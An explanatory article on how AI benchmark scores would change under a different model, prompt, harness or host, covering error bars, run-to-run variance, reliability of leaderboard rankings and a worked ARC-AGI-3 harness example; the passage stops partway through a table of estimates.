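# Estimating what an AI evaluation would have shown under a different model, prompt or configuration

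## What does a reported result establish, and what is a counterfactual one?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a system a set of tasks, scores its output and publishes the result. A fixed set of tasks that many systems can take is called a benchmark, which Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens to a standardized test. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and government testers rely on them. Very often, however, readers want a number that nobody measured, such as the score with a different prompt, the score of a newer version, or the score the model would have received if it had not looked up the answers online. Whether the published score helps with such questions depends on what the evaluator ran and what one is willing to assume about the cases nobody ran.

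### One run and its parts

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a language model 100 questions, and it gets 71 right. The model, here called model A, is the trained network itself, identified by version. The network only takes in and produces text, so software called the harness (many authors call it the scaffold) has to give it each question, supply any tools, such as a web browser, manage its memory and pass on its actions. The harness is part of the configuration, which is everything about the run except the model and the tasks. The configuration also includes the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings that control how random the answers are, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, the limits on time and on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the hardware, the company that hosts the model, and the rule for marking an answer right.

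The score is then a function Y(m, c, T) of the model m, configuration c and task set T. The evaluator reports one value of this function, Y(A, c, T) = 71%. A counterfactual result is a different value, such as Y(A, c′, T) for the same model with another prompt, or Y(B, c, T) for another model under the same conditions. Because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, Y is best understood as the average over many runs, and the reported 71% as one estimate of that average.

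Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, use almost the same notation, but with the scoring rule as a separate argument. They point out that a leaderboard fixes everything but the model at one setting, and that people then interpret the score as a property of the model alone. Their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, shows the problem with this interpretation. An AI agent has to collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, averaged 97.5 out of 100 each, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8. The harness itself handled the retries, the duplicates and the final submission, while the scorer checked the form of the submission and never compared the records with the true ones. The score of 97.5 was therefore an accurate report of Y(m, c, T) but carried almost no information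 about m.

A reported result establishes that a particular model, in a particular configuration, got a certain score on a particular set of tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that publications usually name the model but leave out the harness. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another. Both figures are correct values of the score Y, for the same model in two configurations.

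### What the error bar covers

The usual measure of uncertainty for a score is its standard error, roughly the distance by which the score would typically miss if the evaluator repeated the exercise with fresh questions of the same sort. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for right-or-wrong questions:

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Here s is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For 71 right answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100) ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 62% to 80%. This calculation assumes that the 100 questions are a random draw from a very large imagined population of similar questions, and that another draw would have been a little easier or harder.

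The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the standard error it gives can be far too small. On the reading benchmark DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points, three times the naive 0.44. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, add that error bars of this type are usually much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For a score of 71 out of 100 the problem looks slight, since the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is similar, running from about 61.5 to 79. For 100 out of 100, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero.

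The right error bar also depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on statistical models for evaluations, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The standard error of 4.5 points applies to generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy on these 100 questions has no error from sampling the questions, only variation between runs, so the interval from 62 to 80 is too wide for it.

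Neither version covers a change of configuration. The formula uses only the 100 marks, and if the model saw every question under one prompt, those marks contain no information about how it would have scored under another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point with a simulation. The variance from the choice of prompt, temperature (the main randomness setting) and judge (a model that marks the answers) does not shrink as the evaluator adds questions, so the usual intervals miss the true value more often on a larger test. With 10,000 questions, the standard error on 71% would fall below half a point, but the difference from the score under another prompt would be unchanged.

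### Reports, reruns, estimates and forecasts

Statements about scores come in four kinds, and they need different evidence. All the examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | With prompt 1, model A got 71 of 100 right. | The run itself |
| Rerun | With prompt 2, model A got 76 right. | A new run with the prompt changed |
| Estimate | With prompt 2, model A would get about 75. | Other runs, plus an assumption that connects them to this case |
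| Forecast | Model A's successor, due next year, will get about 85. | Past results, plus an assumption that their trend goes on |

A rerun produces another reported result, for a different value of Y. An estimate concerns a model that already exists, so in principle someone could check it soon, while a forecast can't be checked until the model exists.

BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), makes real estimates of this kind by predicting a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. To test the method, the paper hid a random half of each model's known scores, predicted them, and repeated this ten times. On 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15 percent. That may be good enough for deciding which tests to run first, but it's a loose standard for anything finer. On a score of 71, a 15 percent error would be almost 11 points, more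 than twice the sampling error of the invented test.

In practice the kinds get mixed up, most visibly in launch announcements. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, a newsletter article, Marie (2026) examined four tables from one week in September 2026 that compared a new model with its rivals. She found that they were composites, although such tables look like sets of reruns under one setup. Google took its 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement, while Meta's table gave the same model 68.3%. The gap was wider on AutomationBench, with 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie sees nothing improper in quoting another party's score when the source is clear and the protocol is the same. But a reader who subtracts one column of a composite table from another is estimating a counterfactual, usually without noticing.

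Reruns of competing models seem to be uncommon. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone may download) and found 8 that reran the models they compare against under one setup. Language models classified the reports, so the count may not be exact.

### What a rerun settles, and what prevents one

Rerunning the evaluation is nearly always the best way to answer a question about an average score. A rerun measures Y(A, c′, T) directly, so the evaluator needs no theory of how prompts or harnesses work. Its error is ordinary sampling error, which the evaluator can reduce by asking each question several times.

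Using the same 100 questions helps further, because hard questions tend to be hard both times. Miller recommends working with the question-by-question differences. Suppose prompt 2 brings model A from 71 to 76, with 7 questions newly right and 2 newly wrong. If one treats the two runs as unrelated tests, the gain of 5 points has a standard error of 6.2 points. The paired calculation brings it down to 3.0. Five points is still less than two standard errors, so the better prompt remains unproven, but now it's clear that a few hundred more questions would probably settle the matter. (What would have happened in one particular run, had the agent had ten more minutes, is a harder problem, since a rerun produces a new run and not the old one continued.)

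A rerun is often impossible, and the most mundane reason is missing settings. A second evaluator who has to guess at half the configuration will change several things while meaning to change one, and won't know which of them changed the score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a benchmark result should state: the limit on answer length and what happens when the model reaches it, the rule for extracting the final answer, the prompt and scoring method, the sampling settings, the exact saved version of the model, the exact slice of tasks, and the uncertainty. Marie complains that the September launches disclose very little of this.

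The model may also no longer be available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, matched 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical abstracts with the vendors' retirement dates. In 42% of cases, the vendor had withdrawn the model by the time of publication or was due to do so within two years. Benchmark papers depend on the same commercial services. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, lost access to four of eight models within ten weeks of measuring them. A further model, a version of DeepSeek, had returned no successful answers, and Sarkar later suspected that the time limit in his own software was too short. A quick rerun with a longer limit would have settled the question, but the provider had already retired the model, so the cause remains unknown.

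One remedy is to use models with open weights, which Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving alongside the paper. But commercial models with private weights made up 77.7% of the mentions they counted, and outsiders can't archive those weights. In other cases, the tasks are private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance. Keeping the tasks private prevents models from memorizing the answers, but outsiders then can't repeat the test with a different harness.

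Even when everything else is available, cost remains an obstacle. One rerun of 100 questions is cheap, but testing ten models with every combination of five prompts, four harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort takes 600 runs, and long agent tasks cost far more than questions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

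A rerun measures today's system, which may not be the one in the report. Most evaluators reach commercial models through an endpoint, an internet address at which the provider's computers answer requests, and the provider decides which model runs there and how. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model (a change to c in the notation above), from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model (a change to m). Readers cannot tell from the old result alone whether it still describes the current system. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), an endpoint can keep one dated version name while its serving configuration rotates through many distinct states, all of which the provider considers the same model. The International Network's guide warns of providers that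 serve a model in a degraded state, which average scores may not reveal.

Someone who reruns model A with prompt 2 in October and compares the result with a report from May is therefore measuring the combined effect of the new prompt and five months of unannounced changes. Rerunning prompt 1 on the same day separates the two. The difference between the two October scores is due to the prompt. The difference between October's prompt 1 score and the published 71 gives a rough check for drift, though with 100 questions only a large change would be detectable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer check, which requests a single token at a time and compares the probabilities the model assigns to it. It detected changes as small as one step of further training, but it helps only if someone was already recording these probabilities at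 the time of the original run.

### The assumption of constancy

When no rerun is possible, the number has to come from other measurements, and an assumption comes with it: something measured elsewhere stays the same in the case nobody measured. Suppose a new harness, c′, takes model B from 60 to 68, and nobody has tried it on model A. The natural estimate is

Y(A, c′, T) ≈ Y(A, c, T) + [ Y(B, c′, T) − Y(B, c, T) ] = 71 + 8 = 79

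The arithmetic is simple, but it assumes that the gain is the same for both models. Perhaps model B kept losing track of its files, and the new harness fixes only that problem. If model A never had the problem, its gain could be zero.

Other methods assume that something else stays constant. Some assume that each question's difficulty does, so questions that were hard for twenty models should also be hard for the twenty-first. BenchPress assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores is similar across models, and a forecast assumes that a trend will continue. More sophisticated statistics can make the estimate of what is held constant more precise, but they can't by themselves show that it stays constant in the new case.

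There are good reasons not to assume by default that a result will hold under a different setup. In ComtradeBench's original setup, every model tied. When Zhang and colleagues made the models handle retries and submission themselves and scored their records against the true ones, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero. An estimate that assumed the tie would hold would have been wrong about the gap between these models by almost the whole scale. The benchmark was broken in an unusual way, so this case shows how large the error can get, not how large it usually is. Türkoğlu describes a more ordinary case from model design. Narang and colleagues put many proposed improvements to the Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, into one shared implementation, and most of them failed to improve performance there.

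One can partly test constancy by hiding known scores and trying to predict them, as the BenchPress test did. This checks the assumption only for evaluations that somebody has already run. If the unmeasured case differs from those in an important way, such as a new kind of harness or a model trained quite differently, predicting the hidden scores accurately is weak evidence about it.

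## How far do scores and rankings move when only the configuration changes?

The less scores move when one setting changes and the model and tasks stay the same, the safer it is to assume that a score would hold under another configuration. Measured effects range from undetectable to 40 points. The larger ones come mostly from agent tests and from differences between the companies that host the models, while changing the prompt or temperature on a plain question-and-answer test now seems to have little effect. But scores also vary when an evaluator repeats exactly the same run, sometimes by about as much as when the harness changes.

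### Prompts and temperature on a multiple-choice test

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. According to its article *Why benchmarking is hard*, the average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. Evaluators do differ on these settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* lists the default temperatures of some popular evaluation programs: 0.0 for EleutherAI's, 0.5 for OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 for the one that comes with gpt-oss.

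Epoch AI doesn't claim that the settings caused the six-point gap. The differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and Epoch saw about as much variation with a single implementation. Also, 74 and 80 are the lowest and highest of several averages. The gap between the extremes of several runs is usually larger than the gap between two picked at random, even if the settings have no effect.

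Epoch AI concludes that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models' scores on simple benchmarks, though the effect was not always small. The published GPQA Diamond score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain that ten-point gap. Epoch believes the evaluation settings do, but it inferred this by ruling out other explanations rather than by experiment, because published results often omit the prompt and temperature.

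### Harnesses, hosts and hardware

Agent tests are more sensitive to configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real bugs in software projects, and the harness determines how it reads files, runs tests and recovers from mistakes. Epoch ran GPT-5 and Kimi K2 with three harnesses each. The Decoder reports that scores ranged from roughly 55% to 72% and differed by up to 15 points for the same model. It quotes Epoch's researchers as saying that the harness has the "single biggest impact on the overall performance."

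For open-weight models, the choice of host can matter even more. Epoch also sent the GPQA Diamond questions to GLM-4.6 through 15 providers. The Decoder reports that the model scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. With 198 questions, sampling error is about 3 points, which is too small to explain the gap. Guessing alone would earn about 25% on this test. Lost or truncated answers are a more plausible cause of such low scores than slightly less precise arithmetic on the provider's computers, though the scores alone can't establish the cause.

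Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents do long tasks at a command line, under six hardware allocations and found a 6-point gap in scores. An agent that installs a large software library on a small machine may run out of memory, and the scorer then records a failure even if the model's plan was good.

Each of these figures is the widest gap someone found among the settings they tried. "Up to 15 points" is therefore a poor guess at the effect of the next harness change, which may well be much smaller. But it does show that readers can't ignore a difference in harness.

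### How far a plain repetition moves the score

A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues compares changing the harness with simply repeating a run. It uses τ-bench, in which the agent works as a customer-service representative and a second language model plays the customer. Zhang and colleagues ran three models with each of the benchmark's four harnesses on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task, at temperature 0. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 15.

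| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling (the model issues structured commands) | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (the prompt includes worked examples) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act (actions without written reasoning) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct (written reasoning before each action) | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's score falls from 10 tasks (0.667) to 6 (0.400) when only the harness changes. Its ranking also changes, from a tie with Sonnet under the Act harness to last place under ReAct.

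Zhang and colleagues then reran Sonnet with the same tool-calling harness, changing nothing, and it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, raising its score from 0.733 to 0.867. That increase is half the size of the largest harness effect in the table. They therefore present the table as estimates and claim no significant difference for any model. GPT-4o did better on 6 tasks with the higher-scoring harness and on 2 with the lower-scoring one, a split that happens by chance fairly often. The strongest evidence of a harness effect is that ReAct was the worst harness for all three models. This is only suggestive, because three models would agree on the worst of four harnesses about one time in sixteen even if harnesses made no difference.

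Fifteen tasks and one repetition are too few to show how large run-to-run variation usually is. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment large enough to estimate it, at least for one kind of work. They gave agents four scientific tasks, including estimating the redshift of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA molecules fold. Each task has a published specialist model, and the agent had to find it, prepare the data and write the code to run it.

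They varied five things:

- the information in the prompt, in four steps from nothing extra to a full recipe;
- whether the model wrote out its reasoning and kept it in memory (three levels);
- how firmly the prompt told the agent to check its answer (four levels);
- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes;
- the model, in three sizes of Qwen3.5.

This makes 432 combinations, or 144 configurations for each of three models. They ran every combination five times on each task, 8,640 runs in all. The main score is the share of the gap that the agent closes between the language model alone and the specialist:

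share of gap closed = (S − B) / (R − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model answering directly, and R is the specialist's score. A value of 0 means the agent did no better than the language model alone, and 1 means it matched the specialist.

About 54% of the variance in this measure came from differences between repeated runs of the same combination. The figure pools the three tasks on which the specialist is the better of the two, and it counts only genuine attempts, meaning finished runs that clearly beat a trivial answer. Including failed attempts raises the share to about 61%. Everything the experimenters deliberately changed, including model size, accounts for the rest.

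That percentage depends on the settings and tasks tested. If Wiedmann and colleagues had compared only prompts that differ by a comma, nearly all the variance would have come from repetition, and repetition's share would have been smaller with more extreme settings. The tasks also differed a great deal. Repeated runs agreed closely on predicting promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on), but more than half of the finished runs on the galaxy task weren't genuine attempts. On the RNA task, 72% of the combinations finished in some of their five runs but not in others, which an average over finished runs doesn't show.

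An evaluator can estimate how many runs a comparison needs from the size of a setting's effect relative to this noise. Wiedmann and colleagues divided the range of average scores across a setting's levels by the standard deviation between identical runs. The ratio was 1.5 to 1.9 for information, depending on the task, 0.2 to 1.3 for the model, and about 0.3 or less for reasoning, time and the instruction to check answers. A common rule of thumb is that the number of runs needed at each of two levels, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, is 16 divided by the square of this ratio. An effect of 1.5 therefore needs about 7 runs per level and an effect of 0.25 needs about 250, so a better score from a single run with a longer time limit is almost no evidence about the effect of time limits.

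### When one setting changes the effect of another

These effect sizes are averages over all the other settings, and in some of them opposite effects partly cancel out. An interaction occurs when the effect of one change depends on another factor. The estimate in the previous section, which gave model A the 8 points that model B had gained from a new harness, assumed no interaction between model and harness.

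On one task in ComtradeBench, the trade-records benchmark from the previous section, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models five times with each of two harnesses and scored every submission against the true records. All seven scored 1.0 with the original harness. With the other, which leaves retries and duplicates to the model, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. Scores fell by 0.37 on average, but each model's score fell by 0, 0.6 or 1.0, so the average would have been the wrong prediction for all seven.

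Settings outside the harness also interact. In the experiment with scientific tasks, more time helped the large model finish more often and close more of the gap. The small and medium models also finished more often, but their average score fell. The effect of more time depended on the information in the prompt as well. Agents that were told how to load and call the specialist model scored higher with more time, whereas agents given less information only finished more often.

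Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that more time helps only an agent that knows how to use it or is capable enough to find out, and that other agents continue with an unproductive approach until they have something to submit. Only finished runs receive a score, so extra time may lower the average by letting more weak runs finish, even if no single run gets worse. Wiedmann and colleagues checked for this by comparing only the configurations that finish under every time limit, and the patterns largely held.

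The setting that matters most can depend on the model. For the open-weight models, information had the largest effect and time the third largest. In a repeat of the grid with Claude Sonnet 5, time had the largest effect. An evaluator who had concluded from the Qwen models that time limits hardly matter, and had set a short one to save money, would have underestimated Sonnet 5 in particular.

How a change is implemented also matters. Telling agents in the prompt to check their work had the smallest effect of the five settings. The share of runs that compared their answer with reference data rose only from 19% with the weakest instruction to 22% with the strongest, and about three quarters of the runs checked only the format. When the harness instead offered a tool that scored the current answer against the true solution, that share roughly tripled, and scores rose on every task for both models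 tested. Real deployments don't have a tool with access to the true solution, so the size of the gain won't carry over. Still, the description "the agent verifies its answer" evidently fits at least two configurations with different scores.

Extra resources can also make an agent score lower than the bare model. On the fourth task, a set of 152 astronomy questions, the specialist model is weaker than the language model. The language model got 96.7% right when it answered directly, but averaged 68.5% as an agent with access to the specialist, a drop of 28 points. This happened because the agent used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, including nearly all of those whose prompt never mentioned it.

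### Splitting the variation into its sources

If changing the harness raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount, a leaderboard with a single harness would still rank the models correctly. The order changes only when a harness helps some models more than others, which is called an interaction between model and harness. How far rankings move therefore depends on how large these interactions are compared with the lasting differences between models. Generalizability analysis, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for behavioural measurement, can estimate both. In a school examination, it estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the pupils, the questions and the examiners. Here models take the place of pupils, and harnesses the place of examiners.

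Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to 22 agent benchmarks. Their statistical model describes each attempt by the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds are a sum of separate contributions, and each contribution has its own variance across the data:

| Source of variation | What it means | Can it change the ranking of models? |
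|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models succeed more often everywhere | This is the difference one wants to measure |
| Task | Some tasks are harder for every model | No, if all models take the same tasks |
| Harness | Some harnesses help every model equally | No, if all models use the same harnesses |
| Task by harness | Some harnesses suit certain tasks | No, under the same conditions |
| Model by task | Some models are good at particular tasks | Yes, but it averages out over many tasks |
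| Model by harness | Some models work well with particular harnesses | Yes, and it averages out only over many harnesses |
| Residual | Luck in the single attempt, and anything left over | Yes, but it averages out over both |

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between models. It runs from 0, when the ranking is pure noise, to 1, when a new set of similar tasks and harnesses would give the same ranking. For n_T tasks and n_H harnesses,

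reliability = V_M / ( V_M + V_MT / n_T + V_MH / n_H + V_R / (n_T × n_H) )

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT the model-by-task variance, V_MH the model-by-harness variance and V_R the residual variance. On the log-odds scale, V_R is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

Suppose that the first three variances are all 1. With 50 tasks and one harness, the denominator is 1 + 0.02 + 1 + 0.066, and the reliability is 0.48. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the model-by-task term and the residual vanish, but V_MH stays at 1, so the reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. Adding thousands of tasks would therefore raise it by only about 0.02. With 50 tasks and three harnesses, the denominator shrinks to 1 + 0.02 + 0.33 + 0.022, and the reliability rises to 0.73.

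Extra tasks don't help because they all reach the model through the same harness. A model that handles that harness badly does so on task 51 as well as on task 1, so the evaluator only measures the mismatch more precisely. Running 50 tasks on each of three harnesses takes 150 runs per model. Using those 150 runs for 150 tasks on one harness would give a reliability of 0.49.

The answer changes if the goal is to rank complete systems, each a model paired with the harness it will use. A good fit between the two is a real advantage here, so V_MH counts as signal rather than noise. The variance between harnesses also becomes signal. All the remaining noise shrinks as tasks are added. If the harness variance and the task-by-harness variance in the example are also 1, 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.97 for systems, against 0.48 for models from the same kind of data.

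### Reliability on real leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues' main data set is Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. The other 13 benchmarks come from a collection with very few tasks per benchmark, which they used only to check the pooled results. The estimates for the nine benchmarks follow.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
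|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
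| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097 (on τ-bench Airline). The two benchmarks with about 300 tasks each are among the least reliable for ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers, is the most reliable and has 45 tasks.

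A related measure is how closely two harnesses agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, where agents operate live websites. Which model ranks first on Online-Mind2Web therefore depends heavily on the choice of harness.

The harness also affects which tasks a model solves, even when the total score hardly changes. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. Two runs can both score 60% but solve quite different tasks, so an overall score may not reliably predict performance on one particular type of task.

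To rank models on agent work in general, using several benchmarks helps more than enlarging one. At the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. With nine benchmarks, a mismatch between a model and a harness that occurs on only one of them counts for a ninth of the result. Running all nine in full costs over $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and give a projected reliability of 0.71.

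Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled estimates of model ability against results on four other agent benchmarks. The estimates agreed with the rankings on those benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. But the other benchmarks each shared only 6 to 20 models with the leaderboard, and the advantage was not statistically clear on any of the four.

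All these figures concern rankings, and absolute scores are less reliable. A harness that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the order intact, but it can change whether a model passes a 70% threshold. For absolute scores, differences in difficulty between tasks and between harnesses therefore also count as noise. In the worked example with 50 tasks and one harness, adding a harness variance of 1, a task-by-harness variance of 1 and a task variance of 6 (close to the real value in the pooled data) would lower the reliability from 0.48 to 0.31. On the leaderboard, absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several. Hardy and colleagues call this part of their analysis illustrative because it needs a cruder statistical model, but they advise against relying on absolute scores from these data.

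### What two or three harnesses can support

The formula implies that more tasks can't remove a model-by-harness interaction, but the size of the interaction on a given benchmark has to be estimated from data. Each of the nine benchmarks has two or three harnesses, and most models didn't run with all of them. USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, has 13 models and 14 pairs of model and harness, so only one model ran with both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models did. One or two models are too few to show how much models in general differ in their response to a change of harness, so the estimates for these benchmarks depend largely on the assumptions built into the statistical method.

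For Online-Mind2Web, the central estimate of agreement between harnesses is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, which covers everything from no agreement to a fair amount. For CORE-Bench Hard, the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.95. The data support the claim that changing the harness alters rankings less on CORE-Bench Hard than on Online-Mind2Web, but they don't support much finer distinctions.

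The choice of statistical method can matter more than the data. Hardy and colleagues repeated their analysis with five methods. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for assistants, the estimated share of variance due to the harness was 2% with one method and 47% with another. This disagreement is perhaps unsurprising, because with two harnesses, the variance between them is estimated from only two values.

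The harnesses are also not a random sample. In each benchmark's pair, typically one harness is general-purpose and the other was built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. "Averaged over harnesses" therefore means averaged over this unusual pair. A wider set of general-purpose harnesses might agree with each other better or worse than these do.

Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. Here, reasoning effort is part of the configuration, so some of what they count as lasting differences between models is an effect of settings. The reliability for the trained networks alone could be lower than their figures. Most combinations also ran only once, so luck in the single run can't be separated from the rest of the residual. The leaderboard data therefore can't show whether variation between repeated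 runs contributes as much there as it did in the experiment with scientific tasks.

Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If the models in the worked example were closer in ability, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, reliability with the same 50 tasks and one harness would fall from 0.48 to 0.19. A benchmark that once separated strong models from weak ones may therefore be unable to rank today's leading models, and you can't tell this from its old reliability figure.

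Finally, V_MH is a variance, so even a precise value would give only the typical size of a mismatch between models and harnesses. It would not show which models do worse because of the mismatch, or whether a particular model would gain or lose from a harness it has never used. Hardy and colleagues explicitly exclude causal claims about replacing one harness with another.

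## Does one model's gain from a new harness carry over to another model?

Testing whether a gain carries over requires running two models with the same pair of harnesses. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, come close to this. In July 2026, OpenAI measured the effect of a new harness on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), the non-profit behind the benchmark, measured the effect of a very similar harness on OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. Sol's gain was a poor guide to Astra's.

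### The games and the score

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On every turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the new grid. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by acting. According to the foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

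Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which produce the official scores, and it reserves another 55 for a competition.

The score measures how few actions the agent needs compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level (the upper median among first-time players who finished it) and a is the agent's number of actions, then

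level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, and an unfinished level gets zero. (The benchmark paper prints the cap inside the square. The version here is the official scorer's according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another harness for these games, and it fits the maximum of 115% that the foundation states.)

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished, so the maximum is 100%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

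This score depends on both the levels an agent finishes and the number of actions it takes, so it differs from the share of games or levels solved. An agent that finishes the first four levels of a six-level game with as many actions as the human baseline scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions on each level, it scores 12%. A harness can therefore raise the score by helping the agent finish more levels, use fewer actions on levels it would have finished anyway, or both.

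### What each harness keeps in memory

A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before it replies, and the user normally doesn't see it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's own harness, now called the Standard harness, discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

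OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next. Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, so that the model doesn't simply lose the beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.)

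ARC Prize later added a second harness of its own, the Provider Adapter. Like OpenAI's harness, it keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, but neither organization has shown that the two are identical. OpenAI's harness had a limit of 175,000 tokens, whereas the original had a limit of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers that difference small because nearly all of the text is grids, which its software splits into about one token per character.

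### Three estimates of a missing score

Sol's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8% with the Standard harness. OpenAI's experiment covered only the public games, so Sol's semi-private score with the better memory is unknown. One can estimate it by assuming that the gain is the same on both sets, but the estimate depends on how the gain is measured.

| Rule | What stays constant | Calculation | Estimate for Sol |
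|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | The score multiplies by 38.3 / 13.3 = 2.88 | 7.8 × 2.88 | 22.5% |
| Difference | The score rises by 38.3 − 13.3 = 25 points | 7.8 + 25 | 32.8% |
| Odds ratio | The odds, s / (1 − s), multiply by 4.05 | 0.0846 × 4.05 = 0.342, and 0.342 / 1.342 | 25.5% |

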